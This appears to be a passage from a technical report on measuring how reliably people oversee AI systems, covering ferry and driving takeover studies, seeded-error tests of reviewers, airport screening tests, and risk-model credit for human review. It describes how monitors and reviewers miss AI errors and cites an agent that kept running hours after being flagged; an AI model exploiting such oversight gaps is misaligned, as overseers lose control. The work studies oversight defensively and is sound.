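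| 20 seconds, one ferry, warning | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0 to 0.84 |
| 20 seconds, one ferry, no warning | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.01 to 0.81 |
| 20 seconds, three ferries, warning | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.01 to 0.81 |
| 20 seconds, three ferries, no warning | 8 of 8 | 1 | 0.63 to 1 |
| 60 seconds, all conditions | 0 of 14 | 0 | 0 to 0.23 |

Cheng and colleagues report the probabilities but not the counts. If each participant contributed one session, only the counts above fit all the published fractions. The intervals are calculated from those counts.

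In the network, the probability of takeover failure is 0.31 in the complex condition, with three ferries, and 0.06 with one ferry. The 0.31 is an average over four situations with probabilities of 0.25, 1, 0 and 0. Operators of three ferries nearly always failed or nearly always succeeded, depending on how much time and warning they had. An analyst who used 0.31 in a risk model would be too pessimistic about a supervisor with a minute to take over and much too optimistic about one with 20 seconds and no warning.

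Taking control in time did not guarantee a good takeover. Cheng and colleagues called a takeover adequate only if both boats were at least the combined length of the two vessels away, about 15 metres. The probability of an adequate takeover was 0.20 with 20 seconds and 0.69 with 60. In the network as a whole, the probability of failure while steering was 0.13, rising to 0.15 in the complex condition and 0.39 when both boats came too close.

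These results fit the two-part model of lateness and misjudgement. Ten of the 32 sessions ended in a collision before the operator took control, and 3 of the remaining 22 ended in a collision afterwards. Lateness was therefore the larger problem, whereas the Korean reactor crews misdiagnosed events more often than they were late. The difference makes sense because a boat on a collision course is easy to recognise but leaves little time to act, while a reactor fault is often harder to recognise but leaves more time.

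Boredom had no significant effect on how quickly operators took over (P = 0.16). It affected how close the boats were at takeover, but in the full network it mattered only in combination with the time available. In the larger experiment that produced the data, reported in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) found that 30 minutes of monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Half an hour is short compared with a working shift, so this is weak evidence about supervisors who watch all day.

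### What 32 sessions can support

The comparison between 20 and 60 seconds is convincing. If time made no difference, a split as uneven as 10 of 18 against 0 of 14 would occur only about once in 1,000 experiments. The result also fits the time curves described earlier. A lognormal curve with a σ of 0.57, set to match the network's average of 0.375 at 20 seconds, gives about 0.01 at 60 seconds.

The individual probabilities are far less certain. The result of 1 in 4 is compatible with a true rate from 1% to 81%, and even the failure estimated as certain could have a true probability of 63%. To estimate a probability of 0.25 to within 0.05, researchers would need about 290 sessions for that one combination of conditions, and the experiment had eight combinations, not counting boredom and experience.

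Navigators and gamers took over at much the same speed (P = 0.99), and Cheng and colleagues left experience out of the network. But a comparison of two groups of 16 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one standard deviation, which is large, so the study could have missed a smaller effect. Leaving experience out amounts to assuming that its effect is exactly zero. Some of the arrows in the network may also be there by chance. With five conditions and five measures there were 25 tests, so about one would pass the 0.05 threshold even if nothing had any effect.

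The study is therefore better evidence for a ranking of the conditions than for error probabilities. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset was small and the environment simplified, and they hope to update the tables with more data.

### Drivers and remote operators of automated cars

A group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) has been adapting HRA to automated cars. In *Exploring Performance-Shaping Factors for Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving System Operations*, Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2024) study cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. They treat the driver and the car as a team and look for factors that apply to both. For example, a driver's attention corresponds to how the car's software divides its computing resources, and a driver's experience corresponds to the amount of data and testing behind the software.

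*Human-Autonomy Teams* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2025) extends the list to remote operators who assist fleets of driverless cars from a control room. These operators have additional problems, such as video delays and having to switch between vehicles. Neither paper gives error probabilities. The 2025 paper notes that validation is difficult because few researchers have collected data on remote supervision.

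Correa-Jullian's dissertation, *Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving Systems* (2025), covers driver assistance, transfers of control and remote fleets. Its measured results come from simulator experiments on transfers of control. In these experiments, the automated car followed another at a safe distance and then, at an unpredictable moment, began to tailgate. Drivers had to notice and take over, with a visual warning in half the scenarios.

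UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* reports that the probability of a collision was 6% with timely warnings and up to 52% without them, an increase in the odds of up to 17 times. As in the ferry study, people did much worse when they had to discover the problem for themselves. The team is still refining a network to predict collisions for particular drivers and conditions.

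In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) examine trust as a performance-shaping factor. They recruited 72 people and analysed 50 after removing invalid sessions. Each person drove under all four combinations of warning and traffic and rated the system from 1 to 7 after each.

| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 4.96 | 3.89 |
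| Heavy traffic | 4.35 | 3.89 |

Trust also fell over the session. The share of participants who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle dropped from 74% before the experiment to 28% afterwards.

These trust ratings don't show how trust changes the chance of an error. Participants gave them after each scenario, so a low rating may be the result of a bad takeover rather than its cause. Warnings also raised trust and reduced collisions, so in a simple comparison of trust and collisions, trusting drivers might look safer even if trust made them less watchful. The researchers plan to combine the ratings with reaction times and crash rates, but this work doesn't yet give analysts a multiplier for trust.

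### Borrowed probabilities

Other researchers have used older figures. Grabbe, Brettschneider and Bengler (2024), in *The work organization in teleoperated driving*, needed the probability that a remote operator would make an error when choosing a route or manoeuvre for a stuck vehicle. They found no suitable values, so they used Swain and Guttmann's, which gave a range from 0.01 to 0.3.

In their worked example, a vehicle needs help every 20 minutes, each problem takes 5 minutes to fix, and the operator fails about once an hour, based on an error probability of 0.3. The average time between failures of the whole system is then:

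1 / (1/20 + 1/60 + 5/(20 × 60)) = 14 minutes

This is worse than the vehicle's own 20 minutes because the formula requires both the vehicle and the operator to work. The formula suits a remote driver whose mistakes can stop the vehicle, but it would be wrong for the harm in the running case, where a wrong decision gets through only if both the AI and the reviewer fail.

HRA can also explain a past accident. *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, by Jafarli and Al-Douri, analyses the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The paper divides the crew's response into five tasks, from holding the control column to trimming the aircraft by hand. The crew switched off the system, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the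 manual trim wheel.

The analysis clearly shows how failing to turn off the automatic throttle made a later task nearly impossible. Its probabilities are less informative. High stress and degraded attention raise the chance of mishandling the control column from 0.00029 to 0.0008, but these values come from an earlier general model, not from new measurements of pilots. Jafarli and Al-Douri say future work should also define failure modes for the AI system.

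### Three difficulties with AI

*Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) gives three reasons why the traditional methods are poorly suited to these systems.

- **Including the AI in the calculation.** The methods have fixed task types and factors, and none was designed for AI. Analysts are also unlikely to understand fully how the AI affects people, and a system that keeps learning soon makes the analysis out of date.
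- **Changes in the person's job.** As people come to rely on the AI, they may stop overseeing it in practice while still being responsible for it on paper. The change is gradual, so it is hard to put a number on it.
- **Indirect effects.** AI can alter training needs, staffing, professional status and workplace culture, all of which may affect reliability without appearing in the analysis of any one task.

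Skogstad and colleagues think analysts could partly account for AI by using existing factors, such as interface quality, task complexity or training. But the result depends on which factor the analyst chooses. With SPAR-H's multipliers, the probability of a miss is 0.1 if a confusing AI system counts as a poor interface and 0.02 if it counts as moderate complexity. Skogstad and colleagues would prefer new task types and factors made for AI. The experiments on wrong AI advice are a starting point for developing these, since they measure the advice's effect directly.

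The change in the person's job is harder to deal with. Skogstad and colleagues warn that it would be easy to be too optimistic about people who rarely act but must take control when necessary. The ferry study doesn't resolve this concern, because its participants met an emergency within about half an hour. The indirect effects are harder still, and Skogstad and colleagues leave them to the interviews and observations that come before any calculation.

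### Nuclear operators who take advice from AI

The nuclear industry has used HRA the longest but has no measured error rates for operators advised by AI. *Report 5*, an online summary of how three established methods would handle AI advice, concludes that all three need extending. For example, SPAR-H's dependence equations cannot represent a chain in which an operator's earlier action, the AI's recommendation and the operator's response all affect one another. *Report 5* proposes adding branches to the event tree for whether the AI is right and whether the operator follows it, similar to the four branches of a reviewed decision.

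All the numbers in its examples are illustrative, and as of April 2026 it reported no known data from nuclear trials to replace them. A companion page on the same website makes the same point about language models and calls for simulator studies. The examples suggest that AI reliability and automation bias contribute most of the uncertainty. That result also depends on the invented values, so it can't support a safety case, but it is a reason to measure those two things first.

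### From steering vehicles to reviewing decisions

The ferry study's procedure works for other kinds of oversight. In the running case, the event sequence would start with a wrong AI decision and follow the reviewer's steps to the override. An organisation could then test reviewers under different conditions and count failures at each step.

The closest match to the ferry operators is a person who supervises several AI agents. This person also has deadlines, divides attention between systems and may or may not get a warning. The ferry results suggest testing these conditions together, because operators with a 20-second deadline usually coped when they had either three ferries or no warning, but never when they had both. The 20 and 60 seconds don't transfer to AI agents because they depend on the speed of boats in a canal.

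A vehicle hazard is also much easier to recognise than most wrong text, code or decisions. An operator can see that two boats closing in are dangerous, and after a collision everyone knows that the operator failed. Misjudgement therefore probably causes a larger share of the misses in document review than it did on the ferry.

The ferry and driving tests also did not measure false alarms, because every session included a real hazard. A participant who took control as soon as anything moved would have done very well. A test of people who review AI outputs therefore needs plenty of correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

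*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) distinguishes AI that affects a nuclear plant in real time from AI used offline, for example to plan maintenance. Bye expects oversight to be easier offline because people have more time to analyse the consequences. The extra time should also help people who review text or code, if their quota allows it. But Bye warns that offline mistakes can remain hidden until the plant is running. A defect that a code reviewer misses can also go unnoticed for months, whereas the ferry operators' mistakes had consequences within a minute.

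Finally, the settings differ in what a person must do after noticing a problem. A ferry operator who takes control must still steer past two boats, and 3 of 22 operators failed to do so. A caseworker can stop a wrong decision with one click, so nearly all the risk is in failing to notice it. Programming falls between the two, because a programmer who recognises a defect may still fail to fix it.

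## How can an organisation measure its reviewers' catch rate?

An organisation can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers stop. Ordinary records are not enough because they leave out the errors that nobody noticed. This method is called seeded-error testing, and some industries require it. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out that US clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. They propose a similar test for staff at AI companies who review what automatic monitors flag, and report that no company has yet run one on those staff, at least publicly. Anthropic ran a similar test using planted commands, but with paid testers instead of those staff.

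### Running the test

In the running case, the organisation could proceed as follows.

1. Staff collect wrong decisions, either real AI mistakes that came to light on appeal or correct decisions in which they change a date, an amount or a rule. A specialist confirms that each one is wrong and records its type and severity. The specialist also confirms some correct decisions to serve as controls.
2. Software adds these cases to the normal queue at random times, in the usual format, and assigns them to reviewers at random.
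3. The release system holds every test case, whatever the reviewer decides. Staff try out this block before the first test. If a planted error replaced a real applicant's decision, the system restores the original and sends it for ordinary review.
4. The system records whether the reviewer stopped each error, whether they rejected any controls, and how long they took.
5. An analyst divides catches by trials for each type of error, then weights the types by how often the AI makes them.

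The weighting can change the result considerably. Suppose reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted wrong amounts and 8 of 20 planted misread dates. The simple catch rate is 26 out of 40, or 0.65. But if three-quarters of the AI's own errors are misread dates and the rest are wrong amounts, the weighted catch rate is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.4, or 0.525. Reviewers then miss 9.5 of the day's 20 errors instead of 7.

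The controls are there because an override of an ordinary decision could be either a false alarm or a real catch.

### False weapons on airport screens

Many airports test their X-ray screeners this way. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to introduce at checkpoints. The method, called threat image projection, inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the object was inserted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it.

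The best evidence on how well this works comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). They analysed 1.2 million false images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added one of these images to 2.9% of bags. They couldn't calculate a false-alarm rate because the system gave only the total number of rejected bags, many of which broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids.

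The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. In 1,184 tests of X-ray screening, screeners caught 79% of the items, a lower rate than on the false images. Screeners who scored higher on the images still did better in the covert tests, and their odds of catching the item were almost 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation in image score. The images are therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real weapons they would catch.

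US covert tests have had far worse results. In 2015 ABC News reported that Department of Homeland Security investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a catch rate of 4%. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quoted a source who said a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark".

### Why the two tests disagree

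False images test only whether a screener can read an X-ray, whereas a covert test can involve the whole checkpoint. In one of the 2015 attempts, an investigator set off the metal detector, but screeners then missed the fake explosive taped to his back. After more tests that September, the department's inspector general told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that the failures came from technology and procedures as well as human error.

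The measured catch rate also depends on which items are used in the test. At the European airport, the odds of detection in the hardest covert tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest, after adjustment for other factors. Investigators looking for weaknesses will naturally choose hard cases. The false images can also be too easy. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners thought about a third of them looked unrealistic.

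Covert tests give inflated results if staff recognise them. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in *Aviation Security* (2016) that screeners did worse when a contractor repeated local officials' covert tests at 40 airports. GAO's *TSA Covert Testing* (2019) found that some local officials reused the same test bag, and that at one airport the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint.

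An organisation that oversees AI can run both kinds of test. Planting a wrong decision in the reviewers' queue tests the reviewers alone. Submitting a made-up application with a forged payslip tests the AI system, any automatic filter, the reviewer and the release system together. Pistillo and colleagues favour the wider measure, the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the people. If that share is high, the organisation needs the narrower test to find out whether the reviewers are missing the flaws.

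### How many errors to plant

If reviewers catch a share *p* of errors, their chance of catching all *n* planted errors is *p* to the power *n*. Reviewers with a catch rate of 90% would catch all 29 of 29 planted errors only 4.7% of the time. A perfect score on 29 errors therefore supports a catch rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence.

| Catch rate to demonstrate | Errors needed if reviewers catch all of them | Errors needed if they miss one |
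|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

These numbers apply to each type of error separately. A perfect score on 29 errors spread across six types is weak evidence of the catch rate for any one type.

The test is also hard to pass. Reviewers with a true catch rate of 95% have only a 23% chance of catching all 29, so a failure doesn't show that their catch rate is below 90%. Estimating the catch rate is more useful for most organisations than setting a pass mark.

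### Updating an estimate

Bayesian updating combines what the organisation believed before the test with the test's results. For a catch rate, the arithmetic is simple if the starting belief is written as a number of imaginary catches and misses. A common choice is one of each, which treats every catch rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

After 26 catches in 40 trials, the totals are 27 catches and 15 misses. The estimated catch rate is 27/42, or 0.64, and there is a 95% probability that the true rate is between 0.49 and 0.78. In the running case, reviewers would miss about 7 errors a day, with a range of 4 to 10. The probability that their catch rate is 0.8 or higher, as THERP predicted, is about 1%.

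An analyst who trusted THERP's prediction as much as ten real trials would start with 8 catches and 2 misses instead. The estimate would then be 34/50, or 0.68, with the 40 real trials given four times the weight of the prediction.

The organisation can add each month's results to the totals. When it replaces the AI model, it could halve the old totals, which keeps the estimate the same but widens the range. To estimate a catch rate near 0.65 to within 0.05, it needs about 350 planted errors. At ten a day, that takes 35 working days and about 14 minutes of reviewers' time each day.

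### One reviewer or the whole team

Suppose each of the four reviewers received ten of the 40 errors, and they caught 9, 7, 6 and 4. Even if all four were equally good, chance would produce differences at least this large about one time in eight.

Buser and colleagues calculated how many false images a screener must see before their score reliably reflects their ability. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. On average, screeners needed to see 125 images for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining. A reviewer who gets 2.5 planted errors a day would need about four months to see 214.

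These figures fit a simple formula, reliability = n / (n + 53.5), which gives only 0.16 for ten trials. The best estimate for each person is then a mixture:

estimate = reliability × own score + (1 − reliability) × team average

The four reviewers' estimates become 0.69, 0.66, 0.64 and 0.61, much closer together than their raw scores. This assumes that people who oversee AI systems differ from each other about as much as airport screeners do, which nobody has established. Until the organisation has months of data, it should avoid ranking individuals and use the pooled rate to predict missed errors.

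### When planted errors are too easy

Reviewers may catch planted errors more easily than the AI's own. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) describes a laboratory comparison that the US aviation agency planned before relying on fictional threats. Screeners would look at real and fictional threats, and researchers would compare their hits and false alarms. An organisation could run the same comparison with the AI's real errors and planted ones.

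Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI systems that write and test software, proposes a ratio for this purpose:

ratio = miss rate on the AI's own errors / miss rate on independently planted errors

A ratio above 1 means reviewers miss a larger share of the AI's own errors than of the planted ones. To measure the ratio, specialists have to recheck a random sample of decisions, including those the reviewers approved. In the running case, a sample of 1,500 decisions would contain about 30 errors. If the reviewers had missed 15 of those and 14 of the 40 planted ones, the ratio would be 0.5/0.35, or 1.4. With so few errors, the difference could be due to chance. The recheck would take 250 hours at ten minutes per decision.

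Updating the test items can also distort the catch rate. According to GAO, US officials may replace images that nearly everyone spots, and may reassess images that screeners often miss, to check whether they are unrealistically hard. A change in the average score may then reflect the new images rather than a change in screeners' performance. Test designers can still compare results over time if they keep a fixed share of the old items and no reviewer sees the same item twice.

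### When the test changes the reviewers

Planting errors counteracts the low-prevalence effect by making errors more common. This matters most when the AI is very accurate. Suppose it makes 2 errors a day and the organisation plants 10 more. In the signal detection model used earlier, reviewers who adjust fully to the error rate would catch 40% of errors without planting and 72% with it. If the organisation planted errors for a month and then stopped, the catch rate it measured would be far above the reviewers' usual one.

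One remedy is to plant errors permanently, so that the measured rate applies to normal work. Airports do this partly to keep screeners alert. However, it produces more false alarms, which in this example would rise from 9 a day to 63. To find the rate without planted errors, an organisation can vary how many it plants and see how the catch rate changes as the number falls.

Reviewers can also learn to recognise the tests. At the European airport, scores on the false images rose over four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, but a typical screener saw 345 in six months from collections of about 1,000. In AI review, an odd case number or wording typical of an older model could let reviewers recognise a test.

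To prevent this, the TSA, which runs US airport screening, tells local officials to vary the times of tests and recruit testers from outside the airport. Its headquarters inspectors test several checkpoints at once and leave after the first round, because word spreads quickly. They also exclude results from officers who have faced the same item before. Ghanem recommends keeping the test set secret and rotating it.

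### Errors that nobody has noticed

A test set made from past mistakes contains only the kinds of error that someone eventually found. The organisation can fill some of the gaps by inventing an error for each rule in the rulebook that the AI might misapply. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record the defects found in AI-generated work, how serious they are, how long they took to find and whether a person had reviewed the work. Each defect found late can become a new test item.

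Two auditors working separately can also estimate how many errors both have missed. Suppose they recheck the same approved decisions, and one finds 8 errors, the other finds 6, and 4 of these were found by both. The estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4, or 12. They found 10 between them, so about 2 remain. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to spot, and there is no way to correct it for errors that no auditor could recognise.

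### Cheaper indicators

Ghanem also lists indicators that an organisation can mostly take from its existing records or occasional drills. The paper reports no experiments, so the indicators are proposals.

| Indicator | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate against the AI's known error rate | An upper limit on the catch rate | Whether reviewers override the right decisions |
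| Median review time against the time available | Whether reviewers have time for a proper check | Whether they spend that time looking for errors |
| Share of decisions judged before the AI's answer appears | Whether reviewers could judge independently | Whether they judge correctly |
| Time to stop an agent in a drill | Whether the stop control works fast enough | Whether the supervisor would notice a problem |

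The override rate sets a limit because every catch is an override:

catch rate ≤ override rate / AI error rate

If reviewers override 0.5% of decisions and the AI is wrong 2% of the time, they catch at most a quarter of its errors. An override rate of 2% wouldn't show that they catch every error, because they could be overriding only correct decisions. A reviewer who overrides nothing in 50 decisions may have had no errors to catch, since the chance that 50 decisions contain no errors is 36%. Over a full day of 250 decisions, that chance falls below 1%.

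Review times are most informative when they are very short. If a proper check takes two minutes and the median review takes 20 seconds, most decisions aren't getting a proper check. A long review is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have been reading carefully or answering email.

For people who supervise agents, Pistillo and colleagues suggest adding up three delays: from the agent's action to the automatic flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a fix. They cite an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. Counting reviewed flags would score this case as a success, even though the agent had hours in which it could do more harm.

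## How much credit should a risk model give to human oversight?

Without local test results, a risk model should assume that reviewers stop about half of the AI errors they are able to see and stop, and none of the others. Process engineers give plant operators more credit, commonly assuming that an operator fails to deal with one alarm in ten. In the running case, that assumption would give 2 missed errors a day, while a fuller calculation gives about 11.

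### One failure in ten

Layer-of-protection analysis estimates how often an accident will happen by multiplying the frequency of the event that could start it by the probability that each protective layer fails. Suppose a tank starts to overfill once in ten years, the operator fails to respond to the alarm with probability 0.1, and an automatic shut-off fails with probability 0.01. The tank then overflows about once in 10,000 years.

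Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator fails to take the correct action in a well-designed system. The lowest probability a company can claim is 0.01, and only if it has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps monitoring them. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* allows a company to claim that an ordinary safety alarm reduces risk by a factor of up to ten. That factor covers the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the equipment the operator uses. A company that claims more has to meet the stricter standards for safety instrumented systems.

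HSE lists conditions for alarms that need a failure probability below 0.1. These conditions are also a useful check on a claim of 0.1, and the running case does badly on them.

| Condition for a safety alarm | Running case |
|---|---|
| The alarm is independent of the control system | Reviewers start from the AI's own decision |
| The alarm is obvious and stays on view | Nothing marks the 20 wrong decisions |
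| The operator has trained in a simple written response | Written criteria exist, but applying them takes judgement |
| The company states and verifies workload and performance | Reviewers have 86 seconds for a two-minute check, and nobody has measured their catch rate |

The most important difference is that HSE's 0.1 is the probability of failing to respond to an alarm, and a reviewer who reads every decision gets no alarm.

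Independence is difficult to show even in a plant. HSE's laboratory, HSL (2016), notes that the method requires every layer to be independent of the others and of the control system, and calls this problematic for operators, who often run the process as well as protect it. If a faulty level sensor causes a tank to overfill and also feeds the alarm, the risk model should give the operator no credit for preventing that accident. A reviewer who relies on a summary written by the AI system that made the decision has the same problem.

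### The lowest values nuclear analysts accept

Nuclear analysts also worry about giving people too much credit. *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kolaczkowski, Forester and colleagues, 2005) gives the NRC's recommended lower limits on the error probabilities assigned to operators responding to an accident.

| Stage of the analysis | Lowest recommended probability |
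|---|---|
| First rough estimate, one human failure | 0.1 |
| First rough estimate, several failures in the same accident | 0.05 |
| Detailed estimate, several failures in the same accident | 0.00001 |

They add that 0.5 is often appropriate for the rough estimate of a single failure. HSE and the NRC use 0.1 for different purposes, but both expect evidence or detailed analysis before anyone uses a lower value.

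The limit of 0.00001 allows for rare events that the analysis leaves out, such as an operator's heart attack. In *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010), the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) also proposes limits for single tasks, ranging from 0.0001 when time is short to 0.000001 for a well-practised response with a very long time available. EPRI describes such a limit as a placeholder for causes of failure that nobody has thought of, and acknowledges that the existing limits reflect judgement rather than objective evidence.

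Analysts can also apply a minimum joint human error probability too rigidly. According to *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016), the limit of 0.00001 may have been meant to prompt analysts to look again for shared causes, but people have often treated it as absolute. A model can also count the same shared cause, such as a heart attack, twice if it adds the limit separately to two accident sequences.

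These limits are far below any plausible miss probability for one reviewer, but they become relevant when a modeller multiplies the miss probabilities of several layers. Five independent reviewers who each miss a tenth of the errors would together miss 0.00001 of them, or one wrong decision every 5,000 days in the running case. That figure isn't believable if all five read the same AI summary.

### People and AI systems fail on the same cases

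In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) criticises a laboratory-safety benchmark that judged AI models unsafe because they scored below 70% at identifying hazards. Radpour argues that the important measure is how often the person and the AI both miss a hazard. For a researcher who misses 20% of hazards and an AI that misses 30%, Radpour multiplies the two rates to get a joint failure rate of 6%.

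Multiplying the two miss rates is valid only if the misses are independent. If they aren't, miss rates of 20% and 30% could give a joint failure rate anywhere from 0 to 20%. Radpour recognises this and calls correlated errors the most dangerous case, but expects an advisory AI's errors to be largely unrelated to human lapses of attention. That is reasonable for lapses caused by tiredness, which doesn't affect a language model, but less reasonable for hazards that are difficult to recognise.

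In the 416-rater dataset from Shi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 34.7% of the questions, and committees of three people without AI help were wrong on 37.5%.

| | Share of questions on which both were wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicted if errors were independent (0.347 × 0.375) | 13% |
| Observed, committees without AI help | 22% |
| Observed, committees with Sonnet's help | 28% |

The rise from 13% to 22% is probably because some questions are hard for everyone. It can't be automation bias, since these people hadn't seen the model's answers. If the link between human and AI errors were equally strong in Radpour's example, the joint failure rate would be about 12% instead of 6%.

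A risk model can avoid the independence assumption by using a conditional probability:

P(both wrong) = P(AI wrong) × P(reviewer misses the error, given that the AI is wrong)

In the dataset, unaided committees were wrong on 24% of the questions that Sonnet got right and 63% of those it got wrong, for an overall error rate of 37.5%. A risk model should use only the error rate on questions the AI got wrong as its miss probability. A modeller who used the overall rate instead would underestimate the number of missed errors by about 40%, and by more if people could see the AI's answer.

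The questions in this dataset were difficult by design, so the link could be weaker in other work. The link also varied by subject. Questions that people got right and the model got wrong were relatively common in the tests of deception, while the reverse was common in the tests of bias and fairness. A modeller therefore needs a miss probability from the task in question.

Replacing the human reviewer with a second AI model could increase the overlap in errors. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, while the correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors was 0.60, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors.

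### The running case from start to finish

Suppose reviewers who have plenty of time, and who judge each case before seeing the AI's decision, would miss 30% of the AI's errors. This starting value is illustrative, and the other steps use figures from earlier sections.

1. **Seeing the AI's decision.** The odds of a miss are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying them by 2.2, the figure for Sonnet's help, gives 0.94. This is a miss probability of 0.49.
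2. **Limited time.** On the search curve, 86 seconds leaves a 0.24 probability that the reviewer runs out of time before finding an error they are able to find. The miss probability becomes 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.49, or 0.61.
3. **Automatic flagging.** A filter flags 90% of the errors, and people review only the flagged cases. They now have about 21 minutes for each, so lack of time no longer matters. They stop 0.90 × 0.51, or 46%, of the errors and miss 54%.

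| Arrangement | Miss probability | Errors missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Blind judgement, plenty of time | 0.30 | 6.0 |
| AI's decision visible, plenty of time | 0.49 | 9.7 |
| AI's decision visible, 86 seconds each | 0.61 | 12.2 |
| AI's decision visible, only flagged cases reviewed | 0.54 | 10.7 |
| Blind judgement, only flagged cases reviewed | 0.37 | 7.4 |

The last row shows a good use for the time the filter saves. Blind review is slow, but a reviewer with 21 minutes has time for it, and it prevents about three more wrong decisions a day than letting reviewers see the AI's answer.

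If an organisation measured the 0.30 with reviewers who had only 86 seconds and could see the AI's decision, it should leave out the first two steps.

### A range for the estimate

The starting value and the multiplier are both uncertain. Suppose the unaided miss probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.51, a factor of 2.4 either way in odds, and the multiplier anywhere from 1 to 4.8, a factor of 2.2 either way. In an electrocardiogram study cited by Stein, residents' accuracy dropped from 57% to 48% when a system gave them deliberately wrong readings. That drop multiplies the odds of an error by 1.4, which is within the multiplier's range.

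If the two uncertainties are independent, they combine as:

combined factor = exp( √( ln(2.4)² + ln(2.2)² ) ) = 3.2

The odds of a miss on a flagged error then range from 0.29 to 3.1, and the miss probability from 0.23 to 0.75. The team misses between 6 and 16 errors a day, including those the filter doesn't flag, with a central estimate of 10.7. The range would be wider if it included uncertainty about the filter. If the filter flagged only 80% of errors, the central estimate would be 11.8.

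Kolaczkowski and colleagues say that the upper bound of a human error probability is typically 10 to 100 times the lower bound. The range here is narrower because a miss probability this high cannot rise much before it reaches 1. They also warn that a lognormal distribution can produce probabilities above 1 for common errors. Calculating in odds avoids this problem.

In this example, review reduces the number of wrong decisions by a factor of 1.9 (range 1.3 to 3.3), which is well short of a factor of ten even at the top of the range.

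### What a second reviewer adds

With the filter, the team has enough time for two people to read every flagged case. How much this helps depends on how often the second reviewer misses the same errors as the first. The table applies THERP's dependence equations, assuming that both reviewers see the AI's decision.

| Dependence between reviewers | Probability that both miss a flagged error | Errors missed per day, including unflagged ones |
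|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 6.2 |
| Moderate | 0.27 | 6.9 |
| High | 0.36 | 8.5 |
| Complete | 0.49 | 10.7 |

High dependence is a sensible assumption for two people who start from the same wrong answer. On that assumption, a single blind reader misses fewer errors (7.4) than two readers who both see the AI's decision. Stein cites experiments in which teams responded no better than individuals to problems that an automated system had failed to flag, a result that would be close to complete dependence.

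The equations themselves have weak foundations. As Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out, the THERP handbook gave no documented basis for its three intermediate levels and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years. Yang and Park rewrite the equations so that dependence is a share *a*, which an experiment can estimate:

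a = (m − w × k) / (w × (1 − k))

Here *w* is the number of trials in which the first task failed, *m* is the number in which both failed, and *k* is the second task's failure probability on its own. In a reactor simulator with student operators, estimates of dependence for eight pairs of tasks ranged from 20% to 100%. But the first task in each pair failed only a few times, so one joint failure was enough to produce an estimate of at least 20%. The study is therefore more useful as an example of how to measure dependence than as evidence of how large it is.

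An organisation can use the same formula with planted errors. Suppose the second reviewer's usual miss probability is 0.49. If the first reviewer misses 20 planted errors and the second misses 14 of those 20, *a* is (14 − 9.8)/(20 × 0.51), or 41%, which is close to THERP's 50% for high dependence.

### Slow review by experts

A careful expert review might seem to deserve far more credit than the rushed decisions in the running case. Stein examines such reviews by nuclear regulators, who can spend months on a technical review and years on a licence. Stein's main question is, "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?"

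The advantages of slow review are that reviewers aren't under time pressure, several people usually examine the same submission, and they have to give written reasons that others can challenge. In the two-part model of lateness and misjudgement, the probability of running out of time falls almost to zero, which would lower the miss probability in the running example from 0.61 to 0.49.

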